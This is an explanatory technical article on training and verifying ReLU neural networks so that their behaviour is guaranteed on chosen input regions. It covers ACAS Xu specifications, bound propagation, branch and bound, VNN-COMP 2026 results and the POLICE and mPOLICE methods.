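# Constraining Training So That a Neural Network's Behaviour on a Chosen Input Region Is Guaranteed

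## What does it mean to fix a model's behaviour on an input region?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the network on examples, measures its error (the loss), and changes the weights in small steps to reduce it. The trained network usually does well on inputs that resemble the examples, but an engineer may need a rule to hold for every input in a given range, including inputs that nobody has tried. One option is to train freely and then try to prove the rule for the finished network (post-hoc verification). The alternative is to constrain the training so that the rule holds when training ends, or is at least easy to prove.

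The field's oldest test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its neural-network version takes five measurements of an encounter between two aircraft (distance, angles, speeds) and scores five pieces of advice, from "strong left" to "clear of conflict". The system's designers also wrote rules for it. One rule, described in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards one's own. The rule covers all of the infinitely many combinations of measurements that fit this description.

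### The specification and the training problem

Write f for the network, θ for its weights and R for the input region, a set of inputs such as a box, a polytope (a shape with flat faces) or a small ball around one example. The rule, or specification, then reads:

for every x in R, the output f(x) satisfies condition Q.

An input in R whose output breaks Q is a counterexample, and one counterexample refutes the specification. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, write the same thing as "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where P picks out the region. They work through an ACAS Xu rule about distant, slow intruders. Its region is a box: the distance is at least 55,947.691 feet, one's own speed at least 1,145 feet per second, the intruder's speed at most 60 feet per second, and the two angles can take any permitted value. Its condition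 is that "clear of conflict" must not get the highest of the five scores. (The system follows the lowest score, so the highest one marks the worst action.)

Ordinary training looks for the weights with the lowest loss among all possible weights. *DeepSaDe* (Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel, 2023) defines training with a specification as finding the weights with the lowest loss among only those for which the specification holds.

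Let g(x) be a number that is positive when f(x) satisfies Q and negative when it does not. For a classifier, g could be the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The specification requires the minimum of g over the input region, an infinite set, to be positive. Because the training loss is an average over a finite list of examples, it can be very low even when g is far below zero somewhere in the region.

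### Networks made of linear pieces

Much of the work on this problem concerns ReLU networks, whose structure makes it tractable to prove statements about infinitely many inputs. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the bias, and passes the result z through ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron is on when z is zero or more and off when z is negative. An input's activation pattern is the record of which neurons are on and off.

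As long as the pattern stays the same, each ReLU either always copies its input or always outputs zero, so the whole network is affine, meaning it computes one weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (Plate, Ganzer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the inputs sharing a pattern form a convex polytope, and that the network is affine on that polytope. These affine pieces meet without jumps, so a ReLU network is a continuous function.

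A network with two hidden neurons and one input shows all of this:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), on the region R = [−1, 1].

The neuron ReLU(x + 1) is on throughout R because x + 1 is never negative there. A neuron that is on for the whole region, or off for the whole region, is called stable. ReLU(x) is unstable because it switches at x = 0, so f has two activation patterns on R and two linear pieces. To the left of zero, f(x) = x + 1, which rises from 0 to 1. To the right, f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1. The true range of f on R is therefore [0, 1].

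A linear function on an interval takes its extreme values at the ends. We know that f is linear from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1, so the values f(−1) = 0, f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 1 prove that f(x) lies between 0 and 1 for every x in R. If f were a black box, we would not know where its pieces begin and end, and the same three values would not bound f at any other point.

The number of pieces makes exact analysis difficult. With U unstable neurons there can be up to 2^U activation patterns, and an exact method may in the worst case have to deal with all of them (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025). Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so if all of them were unstable, there could be up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, patterns. Trained networks tend to have far fewer pieces than the theoretical maximum, but stable neurons still matter because making one more neuron stable halves the worst case.

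Two networks can compute the same function but differ in how hard they are to verify. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark based on this in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a report on the annual competition for verification tools. The benchmark uses a tool named Relusplitter, which makes a network harder to verify by turning stable neurons into unstable ones without changing the network's outputs. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends partly on the weights, which are set by training.

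### Why low loss on samples proves nothing about the region

Take the running example with the specification f(x) ≤ 1, which is true. Now add three neurons:

1000 × [ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.501) + ReLU(x − 0.502)].

This sum is zero up to x = 0.5, rises to 1 at x = 0.501, falls back to zero at x = 0.502 and stays there. Suppose the training data lie on a grid with a spacing of 0.01. The enlarged network gives the same output as the old one at all 201 grid points, so its loss is also the same. But at x = 0.501 it outputs 2, which violates the specification.

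With a single input, one could refine the grid, but ruling out an even narrower spike would still require some limit on how fast f can change. With many inputs, a grid becomes impossible. Ten values per input make 100,000 points for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and 10^784 points for a 784-pixel image. Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *POLICE*, reject sampling because the number of points grows exponentially with the dimension of the region.

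The spike is contrived, but violations in trained networks are easy to find. Flinkow and colleagues trained a small classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it labelled 99.30% of the test digits correctly. They then tested the rule that changing every pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, must not move any output by more than 0.05. At random points around the test images, the rule held 85.64% of the time. When they used gradients to search for violations, it held for only 0.49% of the images. A change of 0.3 per pixel is large and the rule is demanding, but the difference between the two results came entirely from how they chose the test points.

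### Why a penalty does not close the gap

The obvious approach is to build the rule into training. A soft constraint adds a penalty to the loss, typically the average of max(0, −g(x)) over sampled points, multiplied by a factor that sets its importance. This penalty raises the loss for weights that violate the rule but still allows them, whereas a hard constraint excludes them.

Penalising violations during training can greatly reduce them without eliminating them. In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) fitted networks to 100 noisy observations of a non-decreasing function on [−1, 1]. They penalised downward slopes at 200 grid points, then checked the slope at 10,000 points after training. The penalty reduced the average share of points with a downward slope from 24% to 0.6%, but only 2 of 100 penalised networks had no violations.

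Their explanation is that the penalty and its gradient are both zero where the rule already holds, so nothing stops the data-fitting part of the loss from pushing the network back into violation. To test this, they used a task with no data to fit, where the penalty was the only term in the loss. The penalty reached zero within about 2,000 steps, and the weights then stopped changing. When a more flexible network was penalised only at fixed grid points, the penalty also fell to zero, but violations remained between the points, much as with the spike above. Wiedemann and colleagues instead propose using an auxiliary network to supply a valid target for the slope. This method left no measured violations in any of the 100 runs, but they note that it does not guarantee that the rule holds away from the grid.

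Training can also penalise the worst point that a search finds in the region, rather than random points. Flinkow and colleagues did this for a gliding drone's controller with four rules, using DL2, a scheme that translates logical statements into loss terms. After training, all four rules held at every random test point, but a new search still found violations in 1.6% to 28% of cases, depending on the rule.

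Goyal and colleagues found the same pattern using a verifier instead of a search. In one task, the networks had to class any song by the Beatles as rock or pop. Training with either of two penalties brought compliance to 99.97% of the songs, yet 42% of the songs had a counterexample nearby under one penalty and 29% under the other. On a loan-approval task, compliance was 100%, but about 0.2% of the applicants still had a counterexample nearby. Perfect compliance on data is therefore weak evidence of compliance throughout a region, even a small one around the data.

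### One fixed region, or a ball around every input

The value of a guarantee also depends on the region. A controller's designer can usually specify the region before training starts. In the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list, the region for ACAS Xu is the fixed ranges of its five measurements, and the region for another set of networks is the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. For the cersyve benchmark, it is the entire bounded state space of a control task with two to six variables. In all these cases, the region used in training can be the same one the controller will operate in, so a proof over it covers every input the controller will meet, provided the measurements stay within their limits.

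For images, almost every point in the box of all possible pixel values is noise, and nobody can write down the set of real photographs. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the usual substitute, a union of small regions around the training inputs. Each region is typically a "ball" of radius ε (geometrically a cube), which contains every image that differs from the given one by at most ε in each pixel. The specification is that the network assigns the correct class everywhere in each region. This substitute works better for images than for text. A language classifier works on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent sentences, and Flinkow and colleagues note that the ball around one sentence may contain no other valid sentence.

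The substitute also has a drawback for images, because training can only work on balls around training examples, while the user cares about balls around inputs that arrive later, and a proof for the training balls does not cover those. Researchers therefore report both clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy, the share for which they can prove that it assigns the correct class throughout the ball. One of the networks in the 2026 competition, trained on small colour photographs for a radius of 2/255, had a clean accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%. These figures estimate how likely the network is to classify a new photograph correctly, and how likely it is that this can be proved throughout the ball. Proving it for a particular photograph requires a separate run of a verifier.

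### Four kinds of training constraint

Post-hoc verification proves a specification only for the final weights. Constraints on training differ from post-hoc verification, and from each other, mainly in which weights their guarantees cover.

A guarantee by construction holds whatever the weights are, because the architecture, or a correction built into it, enforces the specification. No step of training can break it. POLICE (Balestriero and LeCun) shifts the biases in each pass so that the network stays affine on a chosen polytope. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a trainable layer that keeps the outputs within given linear limits for all inputs. Nobody has to prove the specification again after training, but somebody should check that it was the right one and that the software matches the mathematics. Cordeiro and colleagues warn of discrepancies between the real numbers used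 in proofs and the rounded numbers used by computers.

Certified training computes a bound on the worst case, for instance by carrying a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the layers, and includes that bound in the loss. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, contrast this with adversarial training, which searches each ball for a bad input but can miss the worst one, and so gives no certifiable guarantee. A sound bound never understates the worst case, so if it satisfies the condition, it proves the specification for that region at the current weights, though the next update may invalidate the proof. For a single fixed region, computing the bound once more after training can prove the specification for the final weights. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) divides such a region into cells, trains on a bound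 for each, and gives a theorem on when the constraints hold throughout the region. When the regions are balls around inputs, each new input needs its own check.

Training can encourage structure that makes a network easier to verify. For example, a loss term can favour stable neurons, so that a verifier has fewer activation patterns to check. The trained network may still violate the specification, and the entire proof remains to be done.

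One approach is to start with a network that already meets its specification and limit later updates. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) computes a locally invariant domain, a connected set of weight settings around the current one that all provably meet the specification, and moves any update that leaves the set back into it. The guarantee holds whatever data or algorithm produced the update, as long as the new weights lie inside the set. However, the specification is an average, such as accuracy on an earlier task, and is estimated from a finite sample with some probability of error. Some networks in the set may therefore still break a rule somewhere in R.

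## Why not train freely and verify afterwards?

Every constraint complicates training, so an engineer may prefer post-hoc verification, which means training by any method, freezing the weights, and giving the network, the input region and the condition to a program called a verifier. The verifier proves the specification, refutes it with a counterexample, or runs out of time. A sound verifier never reports a false specification as proved. A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, proves or refutes every specification it accepts as input.

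Many verifiers begin with a quick search for a counterexample, often by following gradients. If they find one, verification can stop, because running the network on that input shows the violation. If they don't, they still have to prove that no counterexample exists, which requires bounding the network's output over the whole region.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to get such bounds is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, layer by layer. Suppose that each input x_j of a layer lies between l_j and u_j, and that the layer computes z = Wx + b. The smallest possible z_i combines the lower limit of every input that has a positive weight with the upper limit of every input that has a negative one:

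lower limit of z_i = b_i + Σ (W_ij l_j over positive W_ij) + Σ (W_ij u_j over negative W_ij).

Swapping l and u gives the upper limit. Equivalently, if the input box has centre c and half-width r, the output box has centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU's output never decreases as its input increases, so it maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Computing these bounds for the whole network takes about as much computation as running it twice.

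In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], the two neurons lie in [0, 2] and [−1, 1] before the ReLUs, and in [0, 2] and [0, 1] after them. The last layer subtracts the second neuron from the first, so its lower limit is 0 − 1 = −1 and its upper limit is 2 − 0 = 2.

IBP therefore gives [−1, 2], which is sound but loose, since the true range is [0, 1]. An output of −1 would need ReLU(x + 1) = 0, which happens only at x = −1, and ReLU(x) = 1, which happens only at x = 1. IBP includes −1 anyway because it keeps only one interval per neuron and doesn't track that both neurons depend on the same x.

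The specification f(x) ≥ −0.5 is true, but a lower bound of −1 neither proves nor refutes it, because f need not reach −1 on any input.

### Branch and bound

Smaller regions give tighter intervals. Cut the region at x = 0 and run IBP on each half:

- On [−1, 0], the neurons after the ReLUs lie in [0, 1] and [0, 0], so f lies in [0, 1].
- On [0, 1], they lie in [1, 2] and [0, 1], so f lies in [0, 2].

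Both lower limits are above −0.5, and the halves together cover the region, so this proves the specification.

A branch-and-bound verifier keeps a list of subregions that it has not settled, starting with the full region. It takes one from the list and computes a bound. If the bound proves the condition there, the verifier discards the subregion. If it finds a point there that violates the condition, it stops and reports the point. Otherwise, it cuts the subregion in two and puts both parts back on the list. When the list is empty, the verifier has proved the condition for the full region.

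Cutting the input region into pieces works well when there are few inputs and the specification has some slack. On a piece of [0, 1] with width w, IBP gives an upper bound of 1 + w on the example network's output. Proving f(x) ≤ 1.01 therefore takes 100 pieces, and no number of pieces proves f(x) ≤ 1, even though it is also true. With five inputs, cutting every side into 100 would make ten billion boxes.

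A verifier can also split on an unstable neuron, creating one subproblem in which the neuron is on and another in which it is off. Once every neuron in a subproblem is stable, the network is affine there, and a linear-programming solver can find its exact minimum. This makes branch and bound complete for ReLU networks when the regions and conditions are linear, but each unstable neuron can double the number of subproblems.

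Each such cut also constrains the inputs. In the example, switching ReLU(x) off means x ≤ 0, which shrinks the box from [−1, 1] to [−1, 0] and tightens the other neuron's interval. *Clip-and-Verify* applies this idea throughout a network, using the linear constraints that arise during the search to remove inputs that no longer need checking. On some benchmarks it reduced the number of subproblems by as much as 96%.

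### Linear relaxation

A tighter bound on each piece also saves cuts. CROWN, a method from 2018 on which several leading verifiers build, bounds every neuron by linear functions of the network's input instead of by two numbers. Stable neurons need no approximation, because they are already linear. For an unstable neuron whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, it uses

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), with any α from 0 to 1.

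The right-hand side is the straight line that meets the ReLU curve at both ends of the interval. The verifier starts at the output and substitutes these inequalities backwards, layer by layer, until the bound is a linear function of the input x alone. The minimum of this function over the box is its value at the centre minus the sum of each coefficient's absolute value times the box's half-width in that coordinate.

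In the running example, ReLU(x + 1) is stable and equals x + 1, while ReLU(x) lies between αx and (x + 1)/2. This gives

(x + 1)/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1 + (1 − α)x.

On [−1, 1], the left side is never below 0, and with α = 1 the right side is exactly 1. The relaxation therefore recovers the true range [0, 1] without any cuts, whereas IBP could not prove f(x) ≤ 1 with any number of them. With α = 0, the upper limit would be 2. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent.

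The method looks better on an example with one input and one unstable neuron than it does on larger networks, where the gaps between the ReLUs and their linear bounds add up and the verifier still has to branch. Each bound also takes more computation than an IBP pass. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, *Clip-and-Verify* reports that recomputing all the linear bounds takes up to 10 seconds per subproblem. Existing tools therefore tend to compute the bounds for hidden neurons once, at the start, and improve only the output bound afterwards. Verifier designers have to trade off the number of subproblems against the time each one takes.

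### Why no verifier is fast on every network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether a region contains a counterexample is NP-complete when linear constraints define both the region and the violation. The first half of the proof is that a single run of the network can confirm a proposed counterexample. The second half is that a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them.

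The encoding gives each variable one input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and writes "not C" as 1 − c. The example clause becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

If at least one of the three terms is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. If all three are 0, y is 0. The network adds up the y values of the formula's n clauses, and the total reaches n only if the inputs satisfy the formula. So the specification "the total stays below n" is true exactly when the formula has no solution.

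The inputs must also stay at 0 or 1, although the region contains everything in between. The expression that Katz and colleagues give for this does not exclude the values in between, but adding the condition x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 to the violation does, because the left side is zero at 0 and 1 and positive between them.

A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly, which no known algorithm can do. The difficulty comes from the number of possible activation patterns.

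The theorem is about the worst case as networks grow, so particular networks can still be verified quickly. One benchmark at the 2026 verification competition uses an encoding of this kind for 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools settled all 100.

### ACAS Xu: from days to seconds

The developers of ACAS Xu first stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which was hard to fit on certified aircraft hardware. They then compressed the table into 45 neural networks that take up less than three megabytes in total. There is one network for each combination of the previous advice and a coarse value of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 neurons across six hidden layers.

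Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judged this insufficient, so they wrote ten rules that cover whole regions of encounters and built the verifier Reluplex to check them.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It lets a candidate solution temporarily violate the ReLU equations and repairs them one at a time, splitting on a neuron only after five repairs have failed to settle it. A naive approach would split on every ReLU and solve a linear problem for every possible activation pattern. Reluplex also uses interval arithmetic to tighten the bounds on each neuron's value. After splits on about 10% of the neurons, these bounds often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

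Reluplex could prove rules about real networks, but slowly. The first rule caps the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in 394,517 seconds, an average of two hours and 40 minutes each, and timed out on the other four. Another rule, about a single network, took 50 hours to prove.

Today's tools check the same rules in seconds. The competition uses the ten original rules and applies the first four to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2026, three tools settled every instance, proving that the rule held in 139 and failed in 47. Among these tools, the slowest listed time was 18.1 seconds for Vibecheck and 25.4 seconds for PyRAT. PyRAT proved the first rule for all 45 networks in under three seconds each. Some of the gain comes from hardware, since these tools ran on cloud machines with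 a graphics processor and Reluplex was a prototype built on an ordinary linear-programming solver. Much of the rest comes from better bounds.

Branching remains essential even here. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately basic tool named SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample, runs CROWN and α-CROWN once, and stops without branching if they fail. It settled 92 of the 186 instances, but 149 of 150 on a benchmark of malware classifiers.

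### What verifiers could do in 2026

The competition's scoring discourages guessing. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if the tool supplies an input that violates the rule. All tools run on cloud machines of equal cost. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, and the others score proportionally less.

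The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors, came first with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points and settled 94% of the instances. It had also won the year before, when only seven tools were ranked, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck, a newcomer, came second in 2026 and settled 92% of the instances. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. PyRAT and NeuralSAT came next, some way behind.

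The overall share hides large differences between benchmarks. This table gives the best single tool's result on ACAS Xu and on four sets of image classifiers:

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 (20%) |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 39 | 22 (11%) |
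| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 (20%) |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Vibecheck achieved the TinyImageNet result. α,β-CROWN achieved or shared all the others.

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN could already verify, so the unsolved shares are not estimates for a typical photograph. The tools had 100 seconds for each of the harder images that remained. SuperSimple, which never branches, verified none of them.

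The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances. Some of these instances let only one pixel vary, which probably leaves most neurons stable. The traffic-sign networks are far smaller, but they restrict many of their internal values to +1 or −1, and no tool proved any specification for them. Verifiers still time out even on many networks trained with certification in mind.

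### What a failed check leaves open

A timeout does not indicate whether a property holds. Reluplex timed out on five queries about the ACAS Xu networks. Four concerned the first rule, which later tools proved for every network. The fifth concerned a rule against strong turns when the aircraft are far apart in height. That rule is false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds in 2026.

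A counterexample is more informative, but the rule may be wrong rather than the network. Of the 36 networks for which Reluplex reached an answer, 35 violated the rule that "clear of conflict" must never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away.

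When the network is at fault, the counterexample identifies one bad input, but not how much of the region is bad or which weights to change. Another ACAS Xu rule allows only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the aircraft are well separated in height and the last advice was "weak left". After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input at which the network broke this rule and disagreed with the original lookup table. Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network, but retraining changes the weights, so every rule already proved for that network needs a new proof. Even if the retrained network handles the counterexample correctly, it may still break the rule at nearby inputs.

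With networks this small, an engineer can now repeat the cycle of training and checking many times, because each round of proofs takes seconds or minutes. A proof from a successful round is as good as one from any other method, subject to bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but there is no guarantee that any round will succeed.

A benchmark of small sentence classifiers shows the limits of verification. The networks were trained with an attack that searched the relevant regions for errors. Each of the benchmark's 1,080 specifications requires the right class throughout a box around one sentence and its paraphrases. Two tools settled all 1,080 within 20 seconds each, and 662 of them (61%) were false. Only changing the weights can make those specifications true, so a faster verifier would not help.

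## How can training force a network to be linear on a chosen region?

Balestriero and LeCun's POLICE ("Provably Optimal LInear Constraint Enforcement") keeps the chosen region inside a single activation pattern at every step of training, which makes the network affine there. Without this, a verifier has to branch when the region contains many patterns, and each round of retraining can create more. An affine function on a polytope takes its extreme values at the corners, so running the network once on each corner is enough to check any linear constraint on its outputs.

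POLICE suits cases where an engineer already knows something about the target function, for example that a physical system responds linearly within a certain range. It adjusts the biases of one continuous network, so the output doesn't jump at the region's boundary. Replacing the network's output inside the region with a separate linear function would be simpler, but the two functions would generally disagree at the boundary. POLICE works with any activation function made of linear pieces, such as ReLU, leaky ReLU or the absolute value, but not with smooth ones.

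### Why the corners are enough

The region R has to be a convex polytope, which means that every point x in it is a weighted average of the corners v₁, …, v_P:

x = α₁v₁ + … + α_P v_P, where each α is at least 0 and they add up to 1.

A neuron's pre-activation is its value before the ReLU. According to the theorem behind POLICE, the network is affine on R if, in every layer, each neuron's pre-activation has the same sign at all the corners of R.

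Ataei, Cheong and Butscher (2025), in *mPOLICE*, an extension of the method to several regions, prove this layer by layer. A pre-activation z in the first layer is an affine function of x, so its value at x is the same weighted average of its values at the corners:

z(x) = α₁z(v₁) + … + α_P z(v_P).

An average of non-negative numbers is non-negative, and likewise for non-positive numbers, so the neuron is stable on R. Since every neuron in the first layer is stable, the layer's outputs are affine on R. The next layer's pre-activations are weighted sums of these outputs, so they are also affine on R, and the same argument applies to this layer and every later one.

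The proof has to start at the first layer, because if a neuron's inputs are nonlinear inside the region, its pre-activation can have the same sign at every corner and the opposite sign somewhere inside. For example, a second-layer neuron with pre-activation ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5 = |x| − 0.5 has the value 0.5 at both corners of [−1, 1] but −0.5 at x = 0.

Balestriero and LeCun state that the condition is both necessary and sufficient, but their proof covers only sufficiency, and the condition is not necessary. For example, both neurons in the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) change sign at zero, but their kinks cancel, so the network equals x for every x. The guarantee does not depend on necessity, so the only consequence is that POLICE sometimes alters a network that was already affine. On [−1, 1], it would turn the network above into 2x.

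### The algorithm

For each batch of training data, POLICE sends the corners of the region through the network together with the examples. It does the following at each layer:

1. Compute every neuron's pre-activation z_p at each corner p.
2. Take a majority vote on the neuron's sign s. If at least half of the corners have a positive pre-activation, s is +1, and otherwise it is −1.
3. Shift the neuron's bias by c = s × max over p of ReLU(−s z_p). This is the smallest shift that puts all the corners on the side that won the vote.
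4. Use the shifted bias for both the corners and the examples, apply the ReLU, and go on to the next layer.

Training then computes the loss and its gradient as usual, treating the shifts as part of the network's computation. Since every pass recomputes the shifts from the current weights, the network is affine on R by construction. After training, the engineer adds the final shifts to the stored biases once, which leaves an ordinary network.

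In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], the corners are −1 and 1. The neuron ReLU(x + 1) has pre-activations 0 and 2 at these corners, so it needs no shift. The neuron ReLU(x) has pre-activations −1 and 1. The vote is a tie, which counts as positive, so its bias increases from 0 to 1, the smallest shift that makes both pre-activations non-negative. Both neurons now compute ReLU(x + 1), and f becomes 0 for every x.

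Training must then recover the fit by changing weights. Changing the shifted neuron's trained bias, b, has no effect while b is above −1 and at most 1, because the shift is 1 − b and the total is always 1. At b = −1 the majority vote flips, the neuron turns off on the whole region, and f(x) becomes x + 1. That would be a better starting point, with a mean squared error of 0.17 against the original function instead of 0.67, but the gradient with respect to b is zero, so training does not move b towards −1. Balestriero and LeCun call the majority vote an arbitrary choice and suggest that a rule based on margins could replace it.

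The output layer, which has no ReLU and needs no shift, can correct most of the error introduced by the shift. If training changes the output weight of the shifted neuron from −1 to −0.5 and adds an output bias of 0.25, the network computes 0.5x + 0.75 on the region. This is the best straight-line fit to the original function, with a mean squared error of 0.021. The error cannot reach zero because the original function bends at x = 0.

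### Which linear function does the network learn?

The original f satisfied the rule f(x) ≤ 1, but the best straight line violates it, reaching 1.25 at x = 1. POLICE guarantees that the network is affine on the region, but training determines the slope and offset, so the network can still violate a specification there.

Linearity does make violations easy to find. Evaluating the line at −1 and 1 gives 0.25 and 1.25, which disproves f(x) ≤ 1 and proves f(x) ≥ −0.5. The same check works for a classifier, because the correct class's score minus any other class's score is also affine on R. If all these differences are positive at every corner, the network chooses the correct class throughout the region. Apart from rounding errors, this is a complete proof, and it avoids the branching that makes general verification slow.

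A penalty for violations at the corners can steer training towards a line that satisfies the rule. In the example, the best line that stays at or below 1 is 0.3125x + 0.6875, which raises the error from 0.021 to 0.036. To obtain a particular slope, Balestriero and LeCun propose penalising the difference between the network's slope and the desired one at a single point of R, which is enough because the slope is the same everywhere in R.

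These penalties are still soft constraints, so training may end with some violation left. But because POLICE makes the network linear on R, a linear inequality holds on all of R if the penalty for breaking it is zero at every corner. Penalties on grid points lack this guarantee, and they failed in the experiments by Wiedemann and colleagues because they did not constrain the rest of the region.

The constraint prevents the network from fitting any curvature inside the region. This may matter little if the region is small and the right response there is nearly linear, but it could ruin the fit if the region covers much of the input space. Balestriero and LeCun illustrate the method with plots of two-dimensional tasks, where the fit looks close, but they give no error figures.

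### The cost of passing the corners

Balestriero and LeCun timed one training step, including the forward and backward passes, with batches of 1,024 examples. The region was always a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to D dimensions, which has only D + 1 corners.

| Inputs | Layers | Neurons per layer | Time per step with POLICE | Slow-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 256 | 4.3 ms | 4.5 times |
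| 2 | 4 | 64 | 7.7 ms | 5.7 times |
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 40.3 ms | 1.4 times |
| 784 | 2 | 1,024 | 5.2 ms | 5.5 times |
| 784 | 8 | 1,024 | 20.4 ms | 6.6 times |
| 3,072 | 6 | 4,096 | 202.2 ms | 3.9 times |

Most of the slow-down in the small networks probably comes from the extra operations at each layer, because adding three corners to a batch of 1,024 examples is not enough to make training 5.7 times slower. Balestriero and LeCun used a simple implementation and expected a better one to reduce the slow-down. The corners matter more in the largest network, where each step processes 3,073 of them along with 1,024 examples, four times as many points as the examples alone. The constraint does not slow the network once training is finished.

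Most specifications describe a box, however, and a box in D dimensions has 2^D corners. That is only 32 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but 1,024 for ten inputs, as many as the examples in a batch, and about 10^236 for a 784-pixel image. One could enclose the box in a simplex instead, but the network would then have to be linear on a much larger region. Even with five inputs, the smallest such simplex has 26 times the box's volume.

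For a box, POLICE could compute the shifts without listing the corners. Once it has treated the earlier layers, a neuron's pre-activation is an affine function of the input on the whole box. The formula that CROWN uses for its final bound then gives the minimum over the box from the value at the centre and the coefficients. Finding the coefficients takes D + 1 points instead of 2^D, and the sign at the centre can replace the vote. The published algorithm instead passes every corner through the network.

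### Several regions and the convex hull problem

POLICE handles one region. Applying the same steps to the corners of two separate regions together gives all the corners the same activation pattern. By the theorem, the network is then affine on their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains both regions. For [0, 1] and [2, 3], the hull is [0, 3], so the network would also have to be affine on the gap between them, where no constraint was intended. Treating the regions one after the other does not help, because the shifts for the later region can undo those for the earlier one.

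Ataei and colleagues at Autodesk solve this by giving each region its own activation pattern. At least one neuron must then be on in one region and off in the other, and shifting biases alone may not be enough. Suppose a neuron with pre-activation wx + b and a positive weight w must be on throughout [0, 1] and off throughout [2, 3]. It is on at x = 0 only if b ≥ 0, and off at x = 3 only if b ≤ −3w, which is negative. No bias satisfies both conditions, but changing the weight to −1 and the bias to 1.5 works, because 1.5 − x is positive on [0, 1] and negative on [2, 3].

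mPOLICE therefore changes weights as well as biases. It chooses a sign for each neuron in each region, by majority vote or from the average pre-activation over the region's corners. If two regions get the same sign pattern, it flips the signs of a few neurons in one of them, preferably neurons whose pre-activations are close to zero. It then solves a small quadratic program at each layer to find the smallest change to the weights and biases that gives each neuron its assigned sign at every corner, with an optional safety margin.

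Finding the best signs and weights together is NP-hard. Choosing the signs first avoids that joint search, but it can fail. For example, no weighted sum of a single input is positive on [0, 1] and [4, 5] but negative on [2, 3]. If the chosen signs require this pattern from a first-layer neuron, the quadratic program has no solution.

mPOLICE also differs from POLICE in its guarantee, which comes from correcting the finished network rather than by construction. It repairs the stored weights at intervals, every 50 passes through the data in one experiment, and ordinary training steps between repairs can push a region across a kink again. The guarantee therefore depends on the final repair, after which the weights stay fixed.

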